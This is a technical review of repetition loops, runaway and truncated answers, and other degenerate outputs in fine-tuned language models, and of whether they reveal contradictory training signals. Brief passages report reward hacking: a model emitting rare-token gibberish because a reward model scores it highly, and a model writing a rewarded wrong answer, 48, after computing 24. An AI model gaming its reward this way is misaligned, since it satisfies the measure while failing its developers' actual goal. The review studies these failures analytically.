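# Degenerate outputs as a diagnostic for conflicting signals in fine-tuning

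## What are degenerate outputs, and what would make them a useful diagnostic?

A degenerate output is text from a language model that is broken as text, whatever its content. The model repeats one passage, stops too early, runs on until the software cuts it off, or produces gibberish. These failures are common in fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a narrower body of data to change their behaviour. Developers often take a burst of broken text as a sign that something went wrong in fine-tuning. It is much less clear how much they can infer from it, and whether it points to training signals that contradict each other.

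OpenThinker3-1.5B is a small model that learned to reason by imitating the written solutions of a larger model, QwQ-32B. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave it a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. The task was to split the letters A to L into six alphabetised pairs, sort the pairs, and find the probability that the last pair contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly. It then derived several times that each two-letter word is a sorted pair, and when it reached the pairs with G, it wrote the same statement again and again and never moved on. Under the same settings, it looped in 30% of its answers to AIME problems, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B.

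Looping text can have several causes. The training answers might contradict one another, or the task might be too hard for a model of that size. If the training used rewards, it might have rewarded repetition. The training might also have been fine, and one setting in the software that generates the text might be wrong. Each cause needs a different fix, but the looping text looks much the same in every case.

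### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for every later token.

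Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature adjusts the odds beforehand: the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 they stay as they are. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

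entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

The entropy in this example is about 1.3 bits at temperature 1 and 0.86 bits at temperature 0.5. It is zero when a single token has all the probability. Low entropy means a confident prediction, and a model can be very confident when it is repeating a sentence for the hundredth time.

An answer ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, a special token at which the software stops, or when the text hits a length limit. The model has to learn when to predict this token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exercise that starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and emits malformed speaker markers. Base models can produce degenerate outputs like these even when no one has made a mistake. After a few hundred training steps, the same prompts yield concise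 answers that end properly.

That exercise uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies target answers, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability p of each target token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training minimises the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the target tokens.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge preferred one answer to the other. The loss uses the change in each answer's log probability relative to the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the training. It depends only on the difference between the two changes, and it falls as the preferred answer gains log probability relative to the rejected one. The loss can therefore improve while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log probability falls further.

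In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would choose. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score instead. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the boxed number at the end of the answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. The sentences before the box get no separate score.

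To keep the model from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty:

reward = score − λ · KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log p(new model) − log p(reference model) over the tokens the new model writes, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A stray foreign character to which the reference model assigned almost no probability adds a lot to the penalty, but a loop may add very little, because a language model's probability for one more copy rises with each copy already in the text.

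Developers tend to apply these methods in sequence. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026), the announcement of a small reasoning model for phones, gives the share of looping answers at each stage: 15.74% before fine-tuning, 14.98% after SFT, 4.32% after DPO and 0.36% after RLVR. The company trained against loops directly in the last two stages. For DPO, it made a looping answer the rejected one whenever it had one, and early in RLVR it deducted reward for repeated phrases. The final figure is therefore good evidence that penalising loops removes them, but it does little to show that the rest of the training data was sound.

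### The symptoms and how to count them

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a repetition loop strictly: from some point on, every token equals the token n places later, where n is the length of the cycle. One changed digit breaks that rule, so practical detectors are looser. Pipis and colleagues count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and flag an answer when

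the count of its most frequent 30-gram ≥ 20

The rule takes little compute, but it detects short loops sooner than long ones. If a passage of m tokens repeats exactly, some 30-gram reaches its twentieth appearance after about 19m + 30 tokens. That is 220 tokens for a ten-token phrase and more than 9,500 for a 500-token chain of reasoning, so a short limit on answer length could prevent the rule from detecting the longer loop. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) uses a much more sensitive rule, four repeats over at least 60 characters, so loop rates from the two sources are not comparable. Neither rule is designed to detect repeated ideas when the wording changes. On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake several times in a row, possibly in different words each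 time.

A compression program offers a second way to find loops. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, take the last 10,000 characters of an answer, compress them with the common zlib library, and compute

compression ratio = size of the tail ÷ size of the compressed tail

The test flags an answer if it is long enough and the zlib compression ratio of its tail exceeds 10. Zlib replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier copy. Ordinary English shrinks by a factor of two or three, so roughly three quarters of the tail must be repetition before the ratio passes 10. The test will therefore rarely flag normal text, but it will miss a loop that began shortly before the cut-off.

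Truncated answers are those that the length limit cut off:

truncation rate = answers that hit the length limit ÷ all answers

The truncation rate means little without a baseline. Luo and colleagues trained a small mathematics model on its own answers, with a stronger model grading each token. About half of its rollouts were truncated in the early phase, while accuracy was still improving. Truncation also doesn't imply a loop. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) reproduces an answer containing statements that the problem is impossible, that it is flawed, and that the correct answer may be different. The text continues this way to a cap of 16,384 tokens without ever settling into a fixed phrase, whereas a normal answer from the same model took 488 tokens. Such text is a runaway answer, and only the length counter detects it.

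In a premature stop, the model itself produces the end-of-sequence token too soon. The usual measures of repetition and length don't detect this. A better measure is the share of answers from which a program can extract a final result. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) tracks that share over 4,096 answers at every training step, and separately tracks accuracy among the answers with a result. An answer that has no result and did not reach the length limit either stopped early or got the format wrong. This measure would miss an empty list, since a program can still extract it as a result.

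Gibberish and stray tokens have no equally standard measure. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and excessive special characters among the signs that a model is malfunctioning. A script can count characters from the wrong alphabet. Researchers also monitor the KL term during training because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model.

### Conflicting signals, and two faults that resemble them

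Training signals conflict when no single behaviour on the same kind of input can satisfy all of them. The simplest case is a dataset with different targets for the same prompt. Suppose half the annotators answered a question with "yes" and half with "no". The SFT loss is lowest, at one bit per question, when the model gives each answer a probability of one half, matching its share of the data. Either answer is fluent when sampled, so this kind of conflict doesn't have to produce broken text.

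Prompts don't have to be identical for their training signals to conflict. Pipis and colleagues prove that when a model cannot distinguish n situations that each have a different right action, training spreads the probability over all n actions. If the right action makes up 70% of the data in each of five such situations, the model gives each of the five right actions a probability of 14%. A small model can therefore get contradictory signals from a dataset that looks consistent to the people who wrote it.

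A label can also contradict what the model can work out. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic, 2026) describes a geometry problem whose answer was 24, but training had mistakenly given higher reward for 48. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly computed 24, wrote 48, noticed the mistake, corrected itself and wrote 48 again. Its final answer was 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". Its researchers traced the 48 back through the network and found that an internal feature for saying "48" was already active while the model was reading the problem.

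Two reward terms may also conflict. A developer might reward both correct answers and short ones. On easy questions, one answer earns both rewards. On a hard question, the correct answer is long, so the relative weights determine whether training favors correctness or brevity. Some conflicts of this sort are deliberate, such as the one between the KL penalty and the score it is meant to counteract.

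The remaining kind of conflict arises in preference pairs whose two answers are nearly the same. DPO raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. These effects cancel exactly over a shared opening and nearly cancel after the first difference, so what the model learns depends on a small and possibly accidental difference. This is not necessarily harmful. Liquid AI built pairs that differ only in the token that starts a loop, and kept the probabilities of all other tokens close to the reference model's. This cut looping on hard prompts from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one model, although longer training often created new loops.

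Reward hacking is a different fault, in which some behaviour satisfies the signal completely but isn't the one the designers intended. Lambert's example is a model that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score, so the gibberish succeeds by the only measure in use. Overoptimization happens when training goes too far. The measured score keeps climbing, while true quality rises, peaks and then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model is still getting better at the measure, but the measure is no longer a good stand-in for the goal.

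The training curves should help tell these apart, since contradictory targets keep the loss from falling below a certain level, whereas reward hacking raises the reward. But the categories overlap. A model that answers 48 to the triangle problem earns an unintended reward, which fits the definition of reward hacking, and it counts as a case of conflict only because the model also computes 24.

### What a diagnostic has to do

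A useful diagnostic detects faults without raising false alarms. If an engineer suspects several faults, the diagnostic must also distinguish between them. Medicine has standard terms for the first two requirements. Sensitivity is the share of faulty training runs that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that trigger it. Predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, which is what an engineer needs to know when an alarm goes off.

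An alarm's predictive value depends on how common the fault is. If 10 of 100 runs have contradictory data, an alarm with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% fires on 8 of the faulty runs and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so about 31% of its alarms are correct. If 50 of the 100 runs were faulty, 80% of its alarms would be correct.

Predictive value and sensitivity are easy to confuse. Anthropic reported that answer thrashing often occurred on problems with a wrong label, which is evidence about predictive value. Estimating sensitivity would also require knowing how many wrong labels produced no thrashing. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview weakened the claim about predictive value. Thrashing appeared in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, and in some cases unrelated to wrong labels, the model stumbled over variable names in code, apparently because it had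 memorised certain sequences.

False alarms are a serious problem for loops because models can loop without any fine-tuning. When Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia base models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and used greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations fell into repetition. The loop rate also depends on the prompts. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the harder AIME problems and 13% of those to the easier ones, so using different test sets for two checkpoints can create a false alarm or hide a real one.

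Separating faults is harder still, because the text may not show which fault produced it. Mahaut and Franzon made Pythia produce loops that were identical token for token in two ways, once by letting it continue a sentence naturally and once by showing it a passage twice so that it would copy the passage. Partly different components inside the model sustained the repetition in the two cases. Entropy was low from the start in the natural loops, but in the copied loops it began high and dropped sharply after the second repetition.

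## How does a model fall into a repetition loop, and why does it stay there?

A repetition loop can start for one reason and continue for another. Once the model has repeated a passage, the copies already in the text make another copy more likely, whatever caused the first one. Most language models, fine-tuned or not, will continue a repetition once it has started, so the start usually reveals more about the training.

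### Why a loop continues

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how the probability of each token in a sentence changes as the sentence is repeated. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then gave it texts in which they had repeated one sentence up to 100 times. For example, the model gives "oranges" some probability after "I love", and usually a higher one if "I love oranges" already appears earlier in the text. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. More copies raised the probabilities further, until they levelled off. This self-reinforcement appeared with sentences from Wikipedia and books, and even with strings of random words.

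The model can't have learned to repeat itself by imitating loops in its training corpus, since immediate repeats of a whole sentence make up only about 0.02% of it. Xu and colleagues suggest that it instead learned a shortcut, which is to copy the word that followed the last few words when they occurred earlier. This works well for names and set phrases in a long article, but leads to loops when the model is reading its own output. The tendency to repeat was also stronger for sentences that already had a high probability, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

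Repetition reinforces itself only up to a point. In *When More Becomes Less* (2026), the probability of a repeated word directly after the copies rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20. One clause further on, the probability rose, peaked and had fallen again by 30 copies in all 13 models of the main comparison. Repetition therefore seems to reinforce itself most strongly where the next copy would begin.

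Random sampling can break a loop, but this gets harder the longer the loop lasts. Many systems use top-p sampling, which chooses from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.95. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) proves that, for any threshold above one half, the loop's next token is the only candidate exactly when its probability reaches the threshold. Sampling cannot leave the loop at that position. Even when other tokens remain available, a small chance of escape may not help much. If the model has a 1% chance of leaving the loop at each repetition, about 37% of loops will last through 100 repetitions.

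A repetition penalty lowers the loop token's log odds, log(q/(1 − q)), by some amount d, where q is the token's probability. The lock holds as long as

log odds of q − d ≥ log odds of the threshold

With a threshold of 0.95, a token with probability 0.96 needs a penalty of only about 0.2 to fall below it, but a token with probability 0.999 needs about 4. A mild penalty might stop a loop early on but have no effect a few repetitions later.

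Several groups have looked for the parts of the network that keep a loop going. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small models and compared every neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began. A small group of neurons became much more active, most of them in the last layer and some in the middle layers. Switching them off where the loop began removed the repetition from up to 25% of new texts, or 35% with the best settings. Increasing the activity of randomly chosen neurons also produced many loops, so a network may fall back on repetition when it is disturbed.

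Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for features that increase repetition when strengthened. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into simpler features that people can often interpret. In GPT-2 small, strengthening all of these repetition features in one layer raised a repetition score on list-making questions from 0.37 to 0.72, while strengthening the same number of other features left it at 0.37. The rise is partly to be expected, because the researchers had selected the features for this effect. Weakening the same features lowered the score to 0.19, which is better evidence that they contribute to repetition. On simple factual questions, where the model had repeated itself little, weakening them made almost no difference.

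A loop may also start for one reason and continue for another. In the loops that Mahaut and Franzon obtained from ordinary sentences, two of the attention heads involved in copying became fully active only after the text contained two identical passages. (An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one.) The model may start to repeat for some reason other than copying, and the copying heads may then keep the loop going.

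If so, disabling that machinery should remove the loop and leave the original difficulty in place. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports something close to this. Edits to single neurons removed exact loops, but in models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, hard factual questions still led to endless self-correction. The edits mostly turned exact repetition into constantly reworded doubt because, in the paper's words, "suppressing repetition cannot supply a missing fact". One model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode of a series.

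### Repetition in the training data

One possible origin of loops is ordinary repetition in the text that the model learned from. In 2023, Li, Lan and colleagues, in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured it as the share of word pairs in a text that duplicate another pair in the same text:

repetition rate = 1 − distinct word pairs ÷ all word pairs

They sorted each of five datasets by this rate, cut it into six parts of equal word count, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

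Sorted data might differ in other ways too, so the researchers also trained a model on a full dataset while randomly hiding repeated phrases from its attention. This kept the model from relying on those phrases to predict the next word. On Wikipedia text, it cut the repetition rate of greedy output from 47% to 10%, while hiding random words cut it only to 38%. The human-written text had a rate of under 4%, so some repetition is normal. Hiding repeated phrases also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 22 to 28.

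Fine-tuning data had a similar influence. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a repetition rate of 48% before fine-tuning. The rate fell to 15% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a repetition rate of 5.5%. It rose to 54% when the model was instead fine-tuned on instruction data built from Wikipedia, which had a rate of 10.3%. The two datasets also differ in subject and style, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with hidden phrases. Still, a developer could double or triple a model's repetition rate by choosing a different dataset, even one that contains no contradictions.

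Training text alone does not determine how readily a model falls into a loop. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared 17 existing models. The test started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens, had it pick the likeliest next token from only the last two, and counted how often it ended up repeating one token forever. Pythia-160M did so in 43% of cases and GPT-Neo-125M in 5%, although they are similar in size and were trained on the same corpus. Larger models in both families mostly drifted to the same token, a line break, but only the Pythia models kept repeating it. The test uses only short fragments, and in most models the signal disappears when they see 16 tokens instead of two. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that a comparison of finished models can't refute Li and colleagues' experiments, and nobody has identified why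 models trained on the same text differ in this way.

### Steps that are hard to learn

Instruction-tuned models had become less repetitive by the time reasoning models appeared, but then severe looping came back. Pipis and colleagues studied nine reasoning models from four families on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 7,200 answers per model, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per answer.

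All nine models looped at low temperature, and the larger ones in each family looped less. Among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the loop rate under greedy decoding was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. The smaller version of OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers and the 7-billion version in 10%, compared with 4% for their teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so these students must have learned it imperfectly. Harder problems also produced more loops in every family except Phi-4.

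Larger models are less prone to repetition loops, but they are not immune. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of six Arabic-centred models that all went through a short extra training stage to reduce loops, including the largest, which has 375 billion parameters.

Pipis and colleagues explain the gap between student and teacher with their Proposition 3.1. It is the result behind the earlier example of a model that cannot distinguish five situations, but it also includes an easy step that is available in all of them. Suppose that a solution can be in any of n situations, all equally common in the training data, and each needs a different next step. In every situation the teacher takes the right step with probability 1 − p. With probability p, it does something easy instead, such as restating the problem. The student can't tell the n situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities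 in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the others. Its average loss is

loss = −p · log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) · (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

The probabilities must sum to one. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another must bring no gain, so the ratio of each step's weight in the loss to its probability must be the same for all steps:

p/q₀ = ((1 − p)/n)/qᵢ

The weights p and n · (1 − p)/n also sum to one, so the common ratio is 1. This gives

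q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

Now let p = 0.3 and n = 5. The teacher makes progress 70% of the time, so greedy decoding from the teacher always moves forward. The student gives each of the five right steps only 0.14, while the easy step keeps its 0.30, so greedy decoding from the student picks the easy step. If that step leads back to the same point, the student picks it again, and so loops. With p = 0.3, confusing three situations is enough to make the easy step the student's most likely choice.

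Lowering the temperature makes the student more likely to repeat itself. In this example, the easy step, which is to restate, has a probability of 0.30 at temperature 1. That would rise to about 0.48 at 0.5 and about 0.90 at 0.2. The student gets away from the restatement sooner at high temperature, but the right step is still no more likely than the other four.

To test this, the researchers trained a small network, with about 85 million parameters, to navigate star-shaped graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a central root node, and five paths run outward from the root. The prompt lists all the connections in the graph and gives the end of one path as the goal. In the training examples, a walker moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Beyond the root, each node has only one way forward, which the model can look up in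 the list. At the root, it must determine which path leads to the goal. The model doesn't learn to make this choice from next-token prediction when the paths are long, even though it is big enough to represent the solution.

With paths of four steps, the trained model bounced back and forth between the start and the root under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, less than the 20% it would get by choosing a path at random. With paths of two steps, it learned the choice at the root and almost never looped. The training walks jumped back equally often in both versions, so the restarts in the data caused loops only when the choice at the root was hard to learn.

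In a variant where the training walks sometimes tried a wrong path, raising the temperature to 1 increased accuracy to 72%, but the model's walks were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Similarly, OpenThinker3 rarely loops at high temperature but writes much longer answers than QwQ-32B.

A little repetition in the training data can make such a loop nearly inescapable. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that bounced between start and root indefinitely, the model's probability of going back rose towards 1 as its loop grew longer. Without those examples, that probability stayed roughly constant. At least in a toy model, then, repetitive training data produces the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues observed. A pretraining corpus could easily contain that proportion of repetitive text.

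Real answers are harder to analyse, but one test on the AIME problem about pairs of letters supports the explanation. Pipis and colleagues cut OpenThinker3's answer where the final loop began and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for an insight that would advance the solution. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

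Loops also have triggers other than difficulty. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. It often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", so it had trouble finishing its response. The researchers offer only a tentative explanation. A version with some additional reinforcement learning looped about as often.

### Mistakes that come back

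A model can also loop even when nothing in the task is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, the training walks choose one of the five paths at random, follow it to its end and, if the goal isn't there, return to the start and choose again. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20% and soon find the goal by sampling. The trained model came close to these probabilities, but its small errors persisted. A path that was slightly more likely than the others on one visit to the start tended to be more likely on the next, so greedy decoding chose it again. With greedy decoding, the model took its most frequent path about 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. At every positive temperature tested, accuracy was about 99%.

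The model's preference for its earlier choice must come partly from what it had learned, not just from copying that choice. The second-likeliest option, which greedy decoding never takes, was also the same on consecutive visits in 60% of cases. A small change to the training data removed the loops by lowering a walk's chance of taking a path again by 0.1 once it had visited that path. The model then never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

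The training walks in this version do conflict, because different walks take different paths from the same node, much like several answers to one question in a dataset. Every path is reasonable to try, so the conflict isn't an error, but it leaves the probabilities so close that a tiny deviation decides which path greedy decoding takes.

OpenThinker3 similarly kept restarting an AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22 and making the same mistake. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that in a substantial share of failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, models returned to a line of reasoning they had already rejected. This happened with both greedy decoding and top-p sampling, but less often in larger models.

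### Circular meaning before circular wording

If a model can repeat its reasoning while its wording still varies, a detector might catch the problem before the text repeats. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to study this, LoopBench, with 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method. The other four require the model to keep track of many steps or conditions: the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning and logical paradoxes. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat.

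LoopBench produces far more loops than ordinary tests. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers looped on 62% of LoopBench problems and 7% of AIME 2025 problems. Pipis and colleagues report 49% for the same model on AIME, but they used greedy decoding and a different detector, so their figure is not comparable with the 7%. Numerical loops occurred in all kinds of models. Statement loops were rare in base and instruction-tuned models and much more common in reasoning models.

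Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation, the practice of training a student on a teacher's answers. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but their own figures suggest a partial explanation:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
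| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

As model size increased, statement loops became rarer and numerical loops more common, so the total hardly changed. The disagreement about distillation remains, because one distilled model with 8 billion parameters looped on only 15% of the problems, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B. Training on a teacher's answers evidently doesn't have to make a model loop often.

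The researchers tracked the meaning of a text using hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes internally for each token. They averaged these over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In the statement loops they plotted, the text began to cycle through the same few clusters well before any sentence repeated word for word. The sentences in this phase were worded differently but meant much the same thing. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before a loop, as the model abandoned one attempt after another. Once the wording repeated, attention concentrated on the most recent tokens, which were by then all copies of earlier text.

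The loop predictor builds on this early phase. A simple classifier learned to tell hidden states inside loops from normal ones, which it did with an accuracy of over 99%. Recognising a loop in progress isn't difficult, since counting phrases would do it too. To get a warning in advance, the researchers applied the classifier to each new sentence i, took its score xᵢ, and kept a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

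Here r is the average score in normal answers, so the total grows only when scores stay above normal. The alarm fires when the total stays above a limit for several sentences in a row. On eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text repeated, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also fired on 24% to 34% of answers that never looped.

Those results come from test sets with about as many looping answers as normal ones. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the predictor caught 74% of loops with a 24% false-alarm rate, so about three quarters of its alarms on such a set are correct. If only 7% of answers looped, as on AIME 2025, and both rates stayed the same, only about 19% of alarms would be correct. That could be good enough for a minor intervention, such as sampling the next sentence at a higher temperature, but stopping every flagged answer would cut off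 many that would not have looped.

### Hard steps and contradictory data look alike

The student in Proposition 3.1 loops even though its training data contains no contradiction. Each situation has one right step, and the teacher usually takes it. A loop is therefore weak evidence of conflicting training targets. It is weaker still because loops can have other causes, such as engineering faults or preference training that moves probability to the most likely token (the squeezing effect).

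The probabilities at the point where the loop starts don't settle the question either. Suppose the data did contradict itself, with five different next steps for exactly the same situation, each in 14% of the examples, and a restatement in the remaining 30%. A perfect learner would then have the same probabilities as the confused student, and greedy decoding would loop in the same way.

Training a more capable model on the same data could help tell the cases apart. If it can distinguish situations that the small model confuses, it should loop less often. It can't resolve a true contradiction like this one, because nothing in the input indicates which step to take. The comparison is less reliable with real data, since a large model may memorise contradictory examples by using incidental differences between their prompts.

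If the student was trained on a teacher's answers, a quicker check is to have the teacher continue the student's text from just before the loop. If the teacher solves the problem, the student probably failed to learn a step that the teacher knows. The text has to be cut before the loop begins, because otherwise the teacher may loop too. When Pipis and colleagues cut the answer about divisibility by 22 after its final loop had begun, QwQ-32B also looped in all five attempts.

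## Do contradictory training targets produce degenerate text?

Contradictory targets alone should make a model's answers inconsistent but leave each answer readable. The simplest case is a prompt that appears many times in the fine-tuning data with different labels. Suppose a question about the area of a triangle has the answer 24 in 60% of its copies and 48 in the other 40%. No model can fit both sets of labels, so SFT produces a compromise, which a short calculation can identify.

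### What training does with two labels

Let q be the model's probability for 24, with the rest on 48. The average loss, also called cross-entropy, is

loss = −0.6 · log₂ q − 0.4 · log₂(1 − q)

It is lowest where its slope is zero:

0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q)

The solution is q = 0.6, so the trained model reproduces the proportions in the data. The loss at that point is 0.97 bits, which is the minimum. An overconfident model that gave 24 a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.15 bits on the copies labelled 24 and 3.32 bits on those labelled 48, which raises the average to 1.42 bits.

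It is tempting to imagine the two labels pulling the network in opposite directions until its text falls apart. The way training updates the network suggests otherwise. A network first computes a score for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. On average, SFT pushes each score by an amount proportional to

share of labels − probability

For 24, this is positive while q is below 0.6 and negative above it, so the pushes balance at 0.6. A gibberish token appears in none of the labels, so its share is zero and the push is always downward. Contradictory labels therefore make gibberish less likely at that position, just as consistent labels do. (Preference training also pushes rejected answers down, so near-identical pairs can have other effects.)

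Even at q = 0.6, though, the individual pushes continue. Each copy labelled 48 pushes the score for 24 down in proportion to 0.6, and each copy labelled 24 pushes it up in proportion to 0.4, so they cancel only on average. With consistent labels, the pushes shrink as the model learns, but contradictory labels keep disturbing the weights. At a high learning rate, which makes each update large, this could in principle damage other abilities. The learning rate would then be at least as much a cause as the data.

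At temperature 1, the model outputs 24 about six times in ten. Two samples disagree 48% of the time, but each is a normal answer. At temperature 0.2, the share of 24 rises to 88%. Greedy decoding always produces 24, so a developer who tests only with greedy decoding would see no sign of the conflict. To find it, the developer has to sample the same prompt several times and compare the answers.

The model writes one of the two labels, 24 or 48, rather than a blend of them. A system trained to minimise squared error would output the average of the training labels, 33.6, which matches neither. A language model that writes one digit at a time starts with 2 or 4, then chooses the second digit based on the first. In the training labels, 4 always follows an initial 2 and 8 always follows an initial 4, so the ideal model never writes 28. Longer answers work the same way. If half the target essays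 argue for a policy and half against it, the model can take a side in its opening sentence and stick to it, because the essays it learned from did.

In reinforcement learning, contradictory labels may not even raise the entropy. Suppose an answer checker rewards 24 on 60% of the copies and 48 on the other 40%. The average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This keeps rising until q = 1, so training moves the model towards always answering 24. A KL penalty restrains this. With the penalty, the best odds of 24 against 48 are the reference model's odds multiplied by

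exp(difference in average reward ÷ λ)

If the reference model gives both answers a probability of one half and λ is 0.1, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, and q is about 0.88. The same mixture of labels that leaves an SFT model split between two answers can therefore make a model trained by RLVR favor one of them fairly strongly. High entropy and inconsistent answers are signs of contradictory labels mainly in SFT.

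Pipis and colleagues trained a graph network on randomly chosen paths, which gave it conflicting targets of this kind, and it looped badly only under greedy decoding. The mixture of targets itself did no harm, but each failed walk led back to the start, where the network had to make the same choice again.

### When an answer returns to the same choice

A model that outputs 24 and then ends its answer faces the contested choice only once. An answer in which the choice recurs is more vulnerable. Suppose the training targets disagree about how long a list should be, so that after every item 40% of them stop and 60% add another. Sampling gives lists of 2.5 items on average. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, which is to add an item, so the list never ends if the probabilities stay the same as it grows. In practice the model's predictions can depend on the length of the list,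 and its probability of stopping would probably rise, but the example shows how a harmless mixture of targets could lead to text that doesn't end.

A more serious conflict arises between two parts of the same answer. Suppose the triangle problem has only one label, 48, although the correct answer is 24. Because the labels no longer conflict, the model can memorise 48 and become almost certain of it. But it has also learned from thousands of other problems to calculate correctly and write down the result. When it states the area, its training therefore favours both the memorised 48 and the 24 from its working.

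That still doesn't have to produce a loop. A model could write out the correct working, put 48 on the last line and stop, contradicting itself once in well-formed sentences. To loop, the model must also tend to check its work and correct mistakes, as reasoning models do. Each correction leads to another attempt to state the result, and the memorised 48 interferes with that attempt too.

A rough calculation shows how long this could last. Let r be the probability that the model writes 48 on any one attempt, and assume that it notices every slip and tries again. The average number of attempts is then

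1/(1 − r)

That is 2 attempts if r is 0.5, and 20 if r is 0.95. The true number could be higher, because each 48 already in the text may make the next one more likely, as with the repeated sentences that Xu and colleagues studied. It could also be lower if the model stops retrying. Either way, the text would differ from an ordinary repetition loop, because the model would keep writing and rejecting the same wrong value while the sentences around it could change each time.

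### Answer thrashing

Such text occurs in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes answer thrashing in some training transcripts and reports similar behavior in the previous model, Opus 4.5. The published example is the triangle problem, in which training mistakenly rewarded the answer 48 instead of 24.

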